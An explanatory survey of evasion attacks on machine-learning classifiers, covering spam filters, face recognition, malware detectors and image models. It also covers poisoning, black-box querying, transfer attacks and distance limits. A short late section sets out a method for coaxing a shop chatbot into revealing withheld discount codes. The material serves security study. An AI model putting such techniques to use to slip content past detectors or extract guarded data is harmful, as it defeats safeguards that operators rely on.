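# How machine-learning classifiers are evaded: a model, a sample, a desired output and a property that must be preserved

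## The four parts of an evasion attack

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives the answer they want, while preserving whatever makes the input useful to them. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement to get it past a filter while still promoting the product. Evasion is one of the main subjects of adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) dates the field's first work to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters with a few carefully chosen words. The subject became famous about a decade later, after other researchers found that changes too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph.

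### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Most classifiers compute a number for the input, called the score, and compare it with a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. (With more than two classes, the model usually computes one score per class and picks the highest.) An old-fashioned spam filter is one of the simplest examples. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message to get the score, and blocks the message if the score exceeds the threshold.

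The weights come from examples. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe how a popular type, the naive Bayes filter, arrives at them. Starting from a large pile of mail that people have already sorted, the filter estimates how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio:

weight(word) = log [ Pr(word | spam) / Pr(word | legitimate) ]

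A word that is more common in spam gets a positive weight, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail gets a negative one. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. This assumption lets the filter simply add up the weights, and it matters for everything below because a reader does not understand a message by adding up its words.

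A toy spam filter has a threshold of 1.2 and gives "cheap" a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" a weight of 1.5. (If these weights were natural logarithms, "mortgage" would be about four and a half times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail.) A message offering a cheap mortgage scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. The example is adapted from *AML in Cybersecurity*, a university lecture (Vakanski, 2023) that credits the original to Daniel Lowd.

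Lowd and Meek explain that moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to 0.8 catches more spam, but also blocks a friend's note about a cheap restaurant, which scores 1.0. Raising it to 3 lets the mortgage offer through.

### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker could try to beat this filter by changing the message or by changing the weights. In an evasion attack, the filter is already trained and its weights stay fixed, so the attacker looks for a version of the message that scores low enough. *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023), a short brief from Sandia National Laboratories, lists three conditions for such an attack. The model already exists, the attacker has some way to get data into it, and the attacker cannot meaningfully alter its training or anything else about it.

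In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training to alter the model's weights, for instance by adding doctored examples to the training data. Vakanski describes such an attack on a real spam filter, SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam containing a huge vocabulary of ordinary words, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and it starts blocking people's normal mail. In the toy filter, suppose four everyday words each weigh -0.4. A colleague's message containing all four scores -1.6 and arrives. If poisoning raises each weight to +0.4, the same message scores +1.6 and the filter blocks it.

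*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction. It places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage, when the model processes new inputs. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because someone trains the model to react to a hidden pattern and later presents an input that carries it. A pure evasion attack involves no such preparation, so the attacker has to use weaknesses the model acquired in ordinary training.

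In practice, the model is fixed only until its owner retrains it, which can happen after an attack. In Lowd's original example, the retrained filter raises the weights of "cheap" and "mortgage", gives the spammer's harmless words less credit, and blocks the altered message again. The spammer then starts over against the new fixed model.

### The four parts

Any evasion attack has these four parts:

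1. The model: the trained classifier that the attacker wants to get past.
2. The starting sample: the real message, face, text or program that the attacker begins with.
3. The desired output: the answer the attacker wants from the model.
4. The preserved property: what must stay true of the sample after the change for the attack to be worth anything.

In symbols, given a model f, a starting sample x, a desired output t and a property P, the attacker looks for a changed sample x′ such that

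f(x′) = t and P(x′) = P(x).

An attack is needed only if f(x) is not already t. P can be the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the message still offers a mortgage, or something more detailed, such as a record of what a program does when it runs.

Getting the desired output and preserving the required property are each easy alone. A blank email gets past a spam filter, and an unchanged sample keeps all its properties. The difficulty is in doing both at once, so an experiment that reports only whether the attack produced the desired output measures little.

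In the toy case, f is the filter with its threshold of 1.2, x is the message offering a cheap mortgage, t is "not spam", and P is that a reader can still understand the offer. The spammer adds harmless words, each of which lowers the score by 0.4. Three words lower it from 2.5 to 1.3, which is still above the threshold. A fourth lowers it to 0.9, and the message passes. The reader can still understand the offer despite the four extra words, so P holds and the attack succeeds.

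The spammer could instead delete a word. Deleting "cheap" leaves a score of 1.5, which the filter blocks, while deleting "mortgage" leaves 1.0, which passes. But without "mortgage", readers can't tell what is cheap, so they won't apply for a loan. The model gives the desired output, f(x′) = t, yet the attack fails because P(x′) ≠ P(x).

### The same parts under other names

Researchers describe these parts in different terms and with varying care. The version closest to the formula above comes from Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote talk to a workshop on deep learning and security. Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, starts from a "seed sample" x. A changed sample x′ is an adversarial example, the usual name for the product of an evasion attack, if f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x), where B is the behaviour the attacker cares about.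 For malware, this means the detector's output becomes "benign" while the malicious behaviour stays the same. The new file may otherwise look nothing like the old one.

Evans describes several cases in this way, beginning with the Trojan horse. The classifier is the Trojans' judgement, the output is "gift", and the reality is an invading army. The example is a joke, but it shows that the definition does not depend on neural networks or computers.

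Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. This definition covers the model, the sample and the output, but doesn't explicitly include a property that must be preserved. Elsewhere, their taxonomy describes this property as the changed sample being "similar to the original sample", or as humans still recognising an image as belonging to its original class. Changes to text must preserve its meaning, and changes in cybersecurity must respect the constraints of the application.

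The word "misclassify" in the glossary already implies a fourth part. A model makes a mistake only if the right answer is still what it was before, so the changed sample must at least keep its true class. The attacker needs more than this. The message without "mortgage" is still unwanted bulk mail, so a filter that passes it has misclassified it, and the attack meets the glossary's definition. It still failed for the spammer, because the message sold no mortgages.

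Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) contains most of this structure, but with a cost function in place of a preserved property. The function measures how far an instance departs from a "base instance", which the attacker would ideally send unchanged. The attacker seeks the lowest-cost instance that the classifier labels negative, meaning harmless. In the paper's spam experiments, every changed word adds the same cost. Under that rule, the best attack on the toy filter would be to delete "mortgage", which is one change, rather than add four harmless words, even though deleting "mortgage" removes the offer. The general formula allows a different cost for each feature, so deleting "mortgage" could be given a very high one. But setting the costs this way requires knowing in advance which words carry the offer, which is the same knowledge needed to specify the preserved property.

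### Why a small change is only one choice

Many readers will know a narrower definition of adversarial examples, as inputs with a tiny or invisible alteration. This definition replaces the condition P(x′) = P(x) with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures distance, such as the number of pixels changed or the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is a small limit. Farrell's brief takes roughly this view, on the grounds that attackers who want to stay unnoticed tend to keep their changes small.

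According to Biggio and Roli, the emphasis on small changes comes from researchers who were studying what deep networks learn about objects, not security. The researchers, whose work made adversarial images famous, searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected that this would require a visible change to the object or its background. The changes they found were nearly invisible, which was so surprising that invisibility came to seem like part of the phenomenon.

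For photographs, the narrow definition is a sensible stand-in. If no pixel changes by more than a small amount, a person will almost certainly see the same picture, and a computer can check the limit instantly without human judgement. A distance limit also lets researchers make precise statements about a model, of the form "if the noise stays below ε, accuracy falls by no more than δ". These advantages explain why so much research uses such limits. Evans sorted a batch of papers by the definition they relied on and counted six that used a distance limit and three that used preserved behaviour.

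The stand-in fails when small changes can destroy the property or large ones can leave it intact. The toy filter example showed the first case, since the one-word edit ruined the message and the four-word edit did not. Biggio and Roli recount an example of the second, in which spammers in the mid-2000s moved the whole text of their messages into an attached picture. This changed nearly everything that a word-based filter checked, but the recipient still read the same advertisement. In the summary of another talk, Evans says more generally that attackers may be able to make large changes to an input without losing its malicious behaviour.

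Evans has three further objections to the distance definition. First, every model that gives more than one answer has boundaries between its answers, and a small change can move an input right beside a boundary across it. Every such model therefore has adversarial examples under this definition, so we learn little from the fact that they exist. Second, the limit is an odd one to impose on an adversary, since a spammer is free to change five words or more. Third, the definition treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable, though some are surely worth far more to an attacker than others.

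Evans calls the distance version the "Biggio" definition, which is a little unfair. Biggio and Roli do use a distance limit in their formulas for images, but they call the idea that adversarial examples should be *minimally* perturbed the "main misconception" about evasion. On their account, an attacker who may change a sample up to some limit will use the whole allowance to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Suppose the spammer can add twenty harmless words before readers lose patience. Adding four is enough to pass, with a score of 0.9, but adding all twenty lowers the score to -5.5. If the owner then halves the credit for each harmless word to -0.2, the message with four added words scores 1.7 and is blocked, while the one with twenty scores -1.5 and still passes.

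Their most general formulation drops distance as well. It uses only a set of permitted modifications, which depends on the application. Malicious code, for example, has to keep its intrusive function. Under this formulation, a distance limit is one possible choice of P. It suits cases where an image's appearance must be preserved, but using it elsewhere requires justification.

The preserved property can have more than one component. When Mahmood Sharif, Bauer, Reiter and a colleague attacked facial recognition with printed eyeglass frames, they wanted attacks that a person could physically carry out without looking strange to bystanders. The wearer also had to remain the same person. Sharif's later thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, covers both those glasses and an attack on malware detectors that transforms program files while preserving what the programs do. Although glasses and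 program files have little in common, the same four parts describe both attacks, as well as those involving spam and product reviews.

| Application | Model | Starting sample | Desired output | Preserved property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Filter that scores messages | An email with an offer | "Not spam" | The reader still receives the offer and can act on it |
| Facial recognition | System that matches faces to names | The attacker's own face | Another person's name, or no match | It is still the same person, and nothing looks odd to bystanders |
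| Sentiment classification | Model that labels the tone of a text | A negative review | "Positive" | Human readers still take it to say the same thing |
| Malware detection | Detector that labels program files | A malicious program | "Benign" | The program still does the same job when it runs |

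## The model and the output the attacker wants

The spammer in the toy example knew every weight in the filter, so they could work out in advance that a fourth harmless word would get the message through. Most attackers know less, and what they know largely determines how difficult the attack is. Expressing the desired output as a number helps show why. The condition f(x′) = t is either true or false, so an attacker can't tell from it whether a failed attempt came close.

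### Turning the desired output into a number

Let h_i(x) be the classifier's score for class i. For a target class t, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the attacker's objective as

f_t(x) = max over i≠t of h_i(x) − h_t(x).

The function f_t is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t. (It is separate from the model f in the previous section.) The classifier picks t when f_t is below zero, so the attacker tries to make f_t as low as possible.

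Suppose the three classes score 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the attacker wants the second. The highest score among the other classes is 0.70, so f_2 = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If a changed input scores 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, f_2 is −0.02 and the attack succeeds. Lowering the first class's score below the second's isn't always enough. With scores of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, the third class is highest, so f_2 = 0.38 − 0.32 = 0.06 and the attack fails.

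An attack that wins by only 0.02 is easily undone. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of conference slides for security testers, Pearce and Severi warn that saving an altered image as a JPEG can ruin the attack, because compression changes the pixels. For more safety, an attacker can set a margin κ and count the attack as successful only if f_t is below −κ. If κ is 0.20, the scores above fail, while scores of 0.34, 0.57 and 0.09 pass because they give an f_t of −0.23.

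When a filter has one score and a threshold, the threshold replaces the target's score. The toy message's score starts at 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and adding four harmless words lowers it to −0.3.

Whether the formula uses raw scores or probabilities matters a lot. A neural network usually computes raw scores z_i and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). When one probability is close to 1, changes in the raw scores barely affect the probabilities. For example, raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.9995, 0.0003 and 0.0001. If the attacker raises the second raw score to 4, the gap between the top two raw scores falls from 8 to 6, but the gap in probability only falls from 0.999 to 0.995, so an attacker who watches the probabilities would see almost no change.

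Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared using raw scores with using probabilities in an attack on images of handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes. The attack always succeeded with raw scores, but with probabilities it succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the search kept pixel values within their legal range.

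They then used raw scores to attack a defence called defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The defence made the raw scores about a hundred times larger, so the probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and earlier attacks had no gradient to follow. The attack on raw scores succeeded every time. The defence had mostly prevented attackers from measuring their progress, and a low success rate can always mean that the attacker minimised the wrong quantity.

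### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular class, while in an untargeted attack any class except the right one will do. Facial recognition researchers call the first impersonation and the second dodging. An untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong class has the lowest f_t. In the example, f_t starts at 0.50 for the second class and 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 for the third, so the second looks easier.

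An untargeted attack can't be harder than a targeted one, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. It is usually much easier, because the attacker can head for the nearest boundary, while the chosen class may lie beyond several others. Carlini and Wagner measured how much they had to change photographs to alter the answer of a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. The average L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values) was 0.32 for any wrong answer, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely of the targets they sampled. All three attacks always succeeded, so with full access to the model, getting a chosen answer mainly required more distortion.

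A spam filter or malware detector often has only two possible outputs, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it have the same goal. Applying results from image classifiers with many classes to detectors therefore requires care. An untargeted attack on an image classifier may succeed by making it mistake one dog breed for another, whereas a malware author needs the specific output "benign".

### What the attacker can see

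An attacker with full knowledge of the model, called white-box access, can calculate the gradient of f_t, which describes how quickly f_t rises or falls as each number in the input changes. For the toy filter, the gradient is the list of word weights. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the main reason to study attackers with this much knowledge is to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker who can only submit inputs and see answers has black-box access. If the answers include scores, the attacker learns the value of f_t but has to estimate its slope. Adding one harmless word to the toy message lowers its score from 2.5 to 2.1, so the word's weight is −0.4. Pearce and Severi rank a bare label as good for the attacker, the top class with its score as better, and the scores of all classes as best. The attacker can't calculate f_t from the top score alone, since it leaves out the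 target's score.

With label-only access, the attacker learns only whether f_t is above or below zero. The toy filter returns "blocked" at scores of 2.5, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.3, so the first three harmless words seem to do nothing. Labels become informative near the boundary. Once the message scores 1.3, adding any word with a weight below −0.1 flips the label, so the spammer can test words one at a time.

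Many cases fall between full access and none, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has "zero knowledge". For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know roughly what it examines, because adding code that never runs does not affect a detector that only monitors running programs.

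### What a query costs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker who sees the model's scores and changes each number slightly, one at a time, would need over 150,000 queries to estimate the gradient once. Better methods need far fewer, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically use fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that label-only attacks needed a median of 328 to 9,731 queries, depending on the method and the distance measure. The first attack of this type needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. These attacks typically find an input that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually closer to the original, so the number of queries depends on how close the experiment requires it to get.

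The total is also a poor measure of cost. A social media site doesn't mind if someone uploads hundreds of holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading images its filter flags. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost as

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the filter flags, c_0 is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests of existing attacks, the model flagged at least half of the queries. The attack with a median of 328 queries had 244 flagged. If an ordinary query costs 1 and a flag adds 1,000, that attack costs 244,328, nearly all of it from flags.

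They redesigned several attacks so that fewer queries would be flagged. One version cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Another cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That version would be worth using only if a flagged query were about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

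*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that this approach overlooks the burden of unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged. That is a little harsh, since Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts, but they often gave no weight to unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender, which I find harder to answer on the attacker's behalf.

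### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target. They attack the surrogate with full access, then submit the resulting input to the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that this takes only one attempt at the target, so limits on the number of queries don't stop it.

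The method relies on transfer, the tendency of inputs that evade one model to evade others. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar patterns, and Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which the models' decision boundaries partly overlap. Two spam filters trained on different mail will probably both treat "mortgage" as a sign of spam, but their exact weights will differ. Suppose the real filter matches the toy surrogate except that each harmless word weighs −0.3 instead of −0.4. The message with four added words scores 0.9 on the surrogate and passes, but it scores 1.3 on the real filter, which blocks it. A fifth word lowers the scores to 0.5 and 1.0, and the message passes both.

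The fifth word provides the margin κ from earlier. Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of a margin using two classifiers for digits, each trained on half of the data. The share of attacks that transferred rose steadily as they increased κ from 0 to 20 (in raw scores) and then levelled off near 100%.

Transfer between less similar models is less reliable. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks, using 1,000 photographs and allowing each pixel value to change by at most 16 steps out of 255. This limit is a proxy for the property that must be preserved. The table shows the share of altered images that each model misclassified, for five untargeted attacks built on ResNet-50. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT is a transformer, which has a quite different design.

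| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten small steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Gradients from shuffled and rotated image blocks (BSR) | 99.0% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Gradients from many random transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

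Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on the other two models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits quirks specific to ResNet-50. The last two attacks avoid much of this overfitting by looking for changes that still work when the image is distorted.

An attacker without access to the target model can succeed far less often when they want a particular wrong answer than when any wrong answer will do. The BSR attack, crafted on ResNet-50 and transferred to VGG-16, produced a wrong answer for 96.8% of images but the chosen answer for only 27.2%, even though the targeted version took 300 steps instead of 10. On ResNet-50 itself, the targeted version never failed.

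The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack works. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 image models, some of which had defences against altered inputs. Attackers did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On a dataset of small images, undefended surrogates reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, defended surrogates did better, but by only about 5 points. A model's owner may therefore benefit from not disclosing whether it has a defence.

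*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found instead that attacks consistently transferred better from surrogates trained to resist attacks. It used one attack and allowed larger changes than Fenaux and colleagues did, which might explain the disagreement. The study of 181 models is the better guide to small changes, but neither result establishes which surrogate an attacker should prefer in general.

### Where the owner sets the threshold

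A detector's owner usually chooses its threshold by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. A mail service that handles a million legitimate messages a day would block 10,000 of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. The lower rate requires a higher threshold, which lets more spam through.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how successful an attack appears. A filter might score messages from 0 to 1, with a false-alarm rate of 1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.9. Of 1,000 spam messages, 50 might score below 0.5, 50 between 0.5 and 0.7, 100 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 800 above 0.9. Before any attack, the filter would miss 50 messages at the lower threshold and 200 at the higher one.

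Now an attacker finds a change that lowers every score by 0.2. At the higher threshold, all 800 messages that the filter used to catch get through, so the attack success rate is 100%. At the lower threshold, the filter used to catch 950 messages, and only the 50 that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 get through, so the rate is about 5%. Only the threshold differs between the two cases, so either figure means little unless the paper also reports the false-alarm rate.

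At the higher threshold, the filter misclassified 200 of the messages before any attack, so counting them as successes would credit the attacker with the filter's ordinary mistakes.

### Several models at once

Many systems run an input through more than one model. If any of them can block it, the attacker has to get every model's objective below zero, which means minimising the largest objective. A trick that easily beats either of two filters alone can fail when both are used. Suppose the toy spammer's objective for the first filter is 1.3 − 0.4n after adding n harmless words, and a second filter looks for irrelevant words, with an objective of −1.0 + 0.3n. With three added words, the objectives are 0.1 and −0.1, so the first filter blocks the message. With four, they are −0.3 and 0.2, so the second filter blocks it. No number of added words gets the message past both filters, so the spammer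 has to find another kind of change.

If the system averages its models' scores instead, the attacker again has a single objective, and a very good result on one model can make up for a poor result on another.

Extra models help much less when they share weaknesses. If an attack beats each of three models 80% of the time and its failures are independent, it beats all three about 51% of the time. If it fails on the same inputs for each model, it beats all three 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues built images against four convolutional networks at once, and their basic method fooled the individual networks between 99.4% and 100% of the time. The failure rates add up to 1.2%, so at least 98.8% of the images fooled all four. Those images also fooled the transformer ViT 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the similar momentum attack built on ResNet-50 alone. But the attacker had full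 access to all four networks, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

A system can also have an answer between "block" and "allow". Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that combines several models and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. If an attacker lowers the score only enough to make such a system unsure, an analyst may review the sample, so the desired output has to be a confident "harmless".

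### When the output is free text

A system that produces text has no short list of classes to compare, but an attack's success is sometimes still easy to define. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack by Carlini and Wagner on speech recognition, in which a slightly altered recording makes the system produce whatever transcript the attacker chose. Anyone can check whether the attack worked by comparing the system's transcript with the one the attacker chose.

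Many different chatbot replies might give an attacker what they want, and many others might only look as if they do. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot not to reveal discount codes, and an attacker makes 100 attempts to get one. The chatbot refuses 40 times, chats amiably without giving a code 35 times, invents a code that doesn't work 10 times, and gives a real code 15 times. The attack success rate is 60% if success means avoiding a refusal, 25% if it means getting something that looks like a code, and 15% if it means getting a code that works.

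The attacker also needs something to minimise. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so the attacker can pick a specific reply y and minimise −log p(y | x′), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes y in response to x′. This restores a smooth objective, but only for one wording. If y is "Certainly, here is your code", the attacker may get exactly that sentence followed by a code that doesn't work, and a differently worded reply that reveals a real code would count as a failure. Someone has to try the code at the checkout to find out whether the attacker got what they wanted.

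## The sample and the property that must survive

An attack's output can be tested, for example by trying a discount code at the checkout. The input also needs a test, because the condition P(x′) = P(x) means little without a definition of P and a way to check it. Both depend on where the sample came from and who will look at the altered version.

### Who supplies the sample

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use these considerations to distinguish five kinds of attack. They were criticising a line of research, well over fifty papers by their count, in which the attacker receives a random sample and may change it only slightly.

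| Case | Who chooses the starting sample | What must survive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Not the attacker, who receives a random one | Everything a person could notice | No compelling example in 2018 |
| Content-preserving change | Not the attacker | This particular content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The look or sound of a real input | A disguise that guards won't question |
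| Content-constrained input | The attacker | Some content of the right kind, or a working payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker, who may not need one | Nothing | Fooling the face lock on a stolen phone |

Content-preserving and content-constrained attacks differ in whether the attacker needs one particular item or any item of its kind. A spammer hired to advertise one lender's mortgages has to keep that offer, but a spammer who earns money from any click can advertise watches instead. Suppose an attack gets 50 of 1,000 spam messages past a filter. The hired spammer, who has one message to send, has a 5% chance of success. The other spammer can send any of the 50 that work. An experiment on randomly chosen samples estimates the hired spammer's chances and can badly underestimate the other's.

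The boxing match shows why an attack often doesn't need to be invisible. A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, and a model compares uploads with the copyrighted broadcast. The upload must still show that fight, and viewers must be able to enjoy it, but they will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of someone's television screen. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the viewers want the attack to succeed, and that real pirates already make changes this obvious. A defence that resists only tiny changes to pixels gives no assurance against them.

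Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. A subtle change can help, since it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make one can usually use a visible change or a different starting sample. Many papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

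### Function and plausibility

An attacker may need a changed sample to keep working, to look genuine, or both. Pierazzi and colleagues define these properties separately. An automatic test can often check whether the sample still works, but a person usually has to inspect it to judge whether it looks like a normal member of its kind.

Either property can survive without the other. A program may still work even though its code looks strange enough to make any analyst who opens it suspicious, and an ordinary-looking program may crash on launch.

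Which of the two matters depends on who sees the sample. The boxing fans need to preserve only its function. In another of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, a group of people banned from a building try to get one member past its face-recognition cameras. Guards at the entrance don't know the banned faces, but they make sure that every face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The disguise therefore has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face, though it needn't look like the attacker's own. Without guards, the attackers could show the cameras anything, and the case would be unconstrained.

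Sometimes the people who view a sample are neither working with the attacker nor checking it for tampering. For example, someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person needs the victim to remain recognisable to such viewers.

Plausibility also depends on the setting. An attacker might give a voice assistant a secret command through a short burst of noise or through a nearly normal recording of speech. Gilmer and colleagues say that how much less suspicious the recording would seem than the noise depends on where people hear it.

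### Distance limits

The most common property test measures how far the changed sample is from the original. Let δ = x′ − x be the list of changes to the numbers in the input. Three measures, called norms, are in wide use:

- L0 is the number of entries in δ that are not zero, or how many numbers changed.
- L2, as defined earlier, is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the size of the largest entry, or the biggest change to any one number.

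If an attack changes four pixels by 0, 3, −4 and 0, then L0 = 2, L2 = √(9 + 16) = 5 and L∞ = 4. A limit on L0 allows large changes to a few pixels, such as a small sticker, while a limit on L∞ allows small changes to every pixel. Changing 100 pixels by 1 each gives the same L2 distance as changing one pixel by 10, which is 10, but L0 is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Researchers have often adopted pixel norms out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

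A distance limit can exclude large changes that do no harm. If a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change under all three norms, yet a person would see the same stripes. Ordinary photographs change less when shifted, but Gilmer and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is still a large change for most images under any of these norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations.

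These excluded changes matter because models make mistakes on them. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applied a range of natural, meaning-preserving changes to pictures, without searching for the model's weak points, and asked a small vision-language model multiple-choice questions about the pictures. At least one of the changes altered the model's answer for about 37.6% of the pictures. The figure would be lower for any single change, and larger models may do better.

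### Small changes that alter the true class

A distance limit can also allow changes that destroy the property. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. People read the new image as a 5, but some models built to resist small changes still classified it as a 3. The usual evaluation would count this as a success for the defence, because the change was within the limit and the model's output stayed the same.

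They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. If O(x) is the label that people give to x, the image satisfies

f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This reverses the usual attack, in which the true class stays the same and the model's answer changes.

To make these images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit and searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then altered the first image to look more like the second while keeping it close to the original. They made 100 images under L0 and 100 at each of two L∞ limits, and asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and untouched digits. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

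By this standard, 55 of the 100 L0 images changed class, typically with about 25 pixels altered. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 21 of 100 images changed class under an L∞ limit of 0.3, and 37 did under a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand, and 88% of those images changed class at a limit of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, its designers had proved that it would give the correct original label after any change within an L∞ limit of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even in cases where the answer should have changed.

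Defences made this problem worse. On the L0 images that people now put in a different class, an undefended model agreed with the new human label 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a model designed to resist L0 changes.

A given image may have no single suitable limit on the size of changes. Suppose a change of size 20 turns a 3 into a 5, while a harmless shift of the same 3 has size 60. A defence with a limit of 15 doesn't cover the shift. A limit of 60 covers it, but also requires the model to classify the 5 as a 3.

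A better measure of distance would solve this if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had the measure could keep one labelled example of each class and classify every new image correctly by choosing the label of the nearest example.

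The experiments used simple digits and allowed very large changes. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image completely grey, so it isn't surprising that a limit of 0.4 allows a lot of damage. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only data for which anyone had built models that resisted large changes.

Later work found the problem on photographs at a much smaller limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model using 10,000 small colour photographs and the standard L∞ limit of 8/255. The model misclassified 2,629 of the altered photographs. Three people and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629, and the researchers judged 727 invalid because the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid photographs, most of the people gave the same wrong answer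 as the model.

More than a quarter of the apparent successes were therefore not clear mistakes by the model. Removing the invalid pictures raised its measured accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get only about 90% of the full set right, so a model that scored 100% would be agreeing with labels that people reject.

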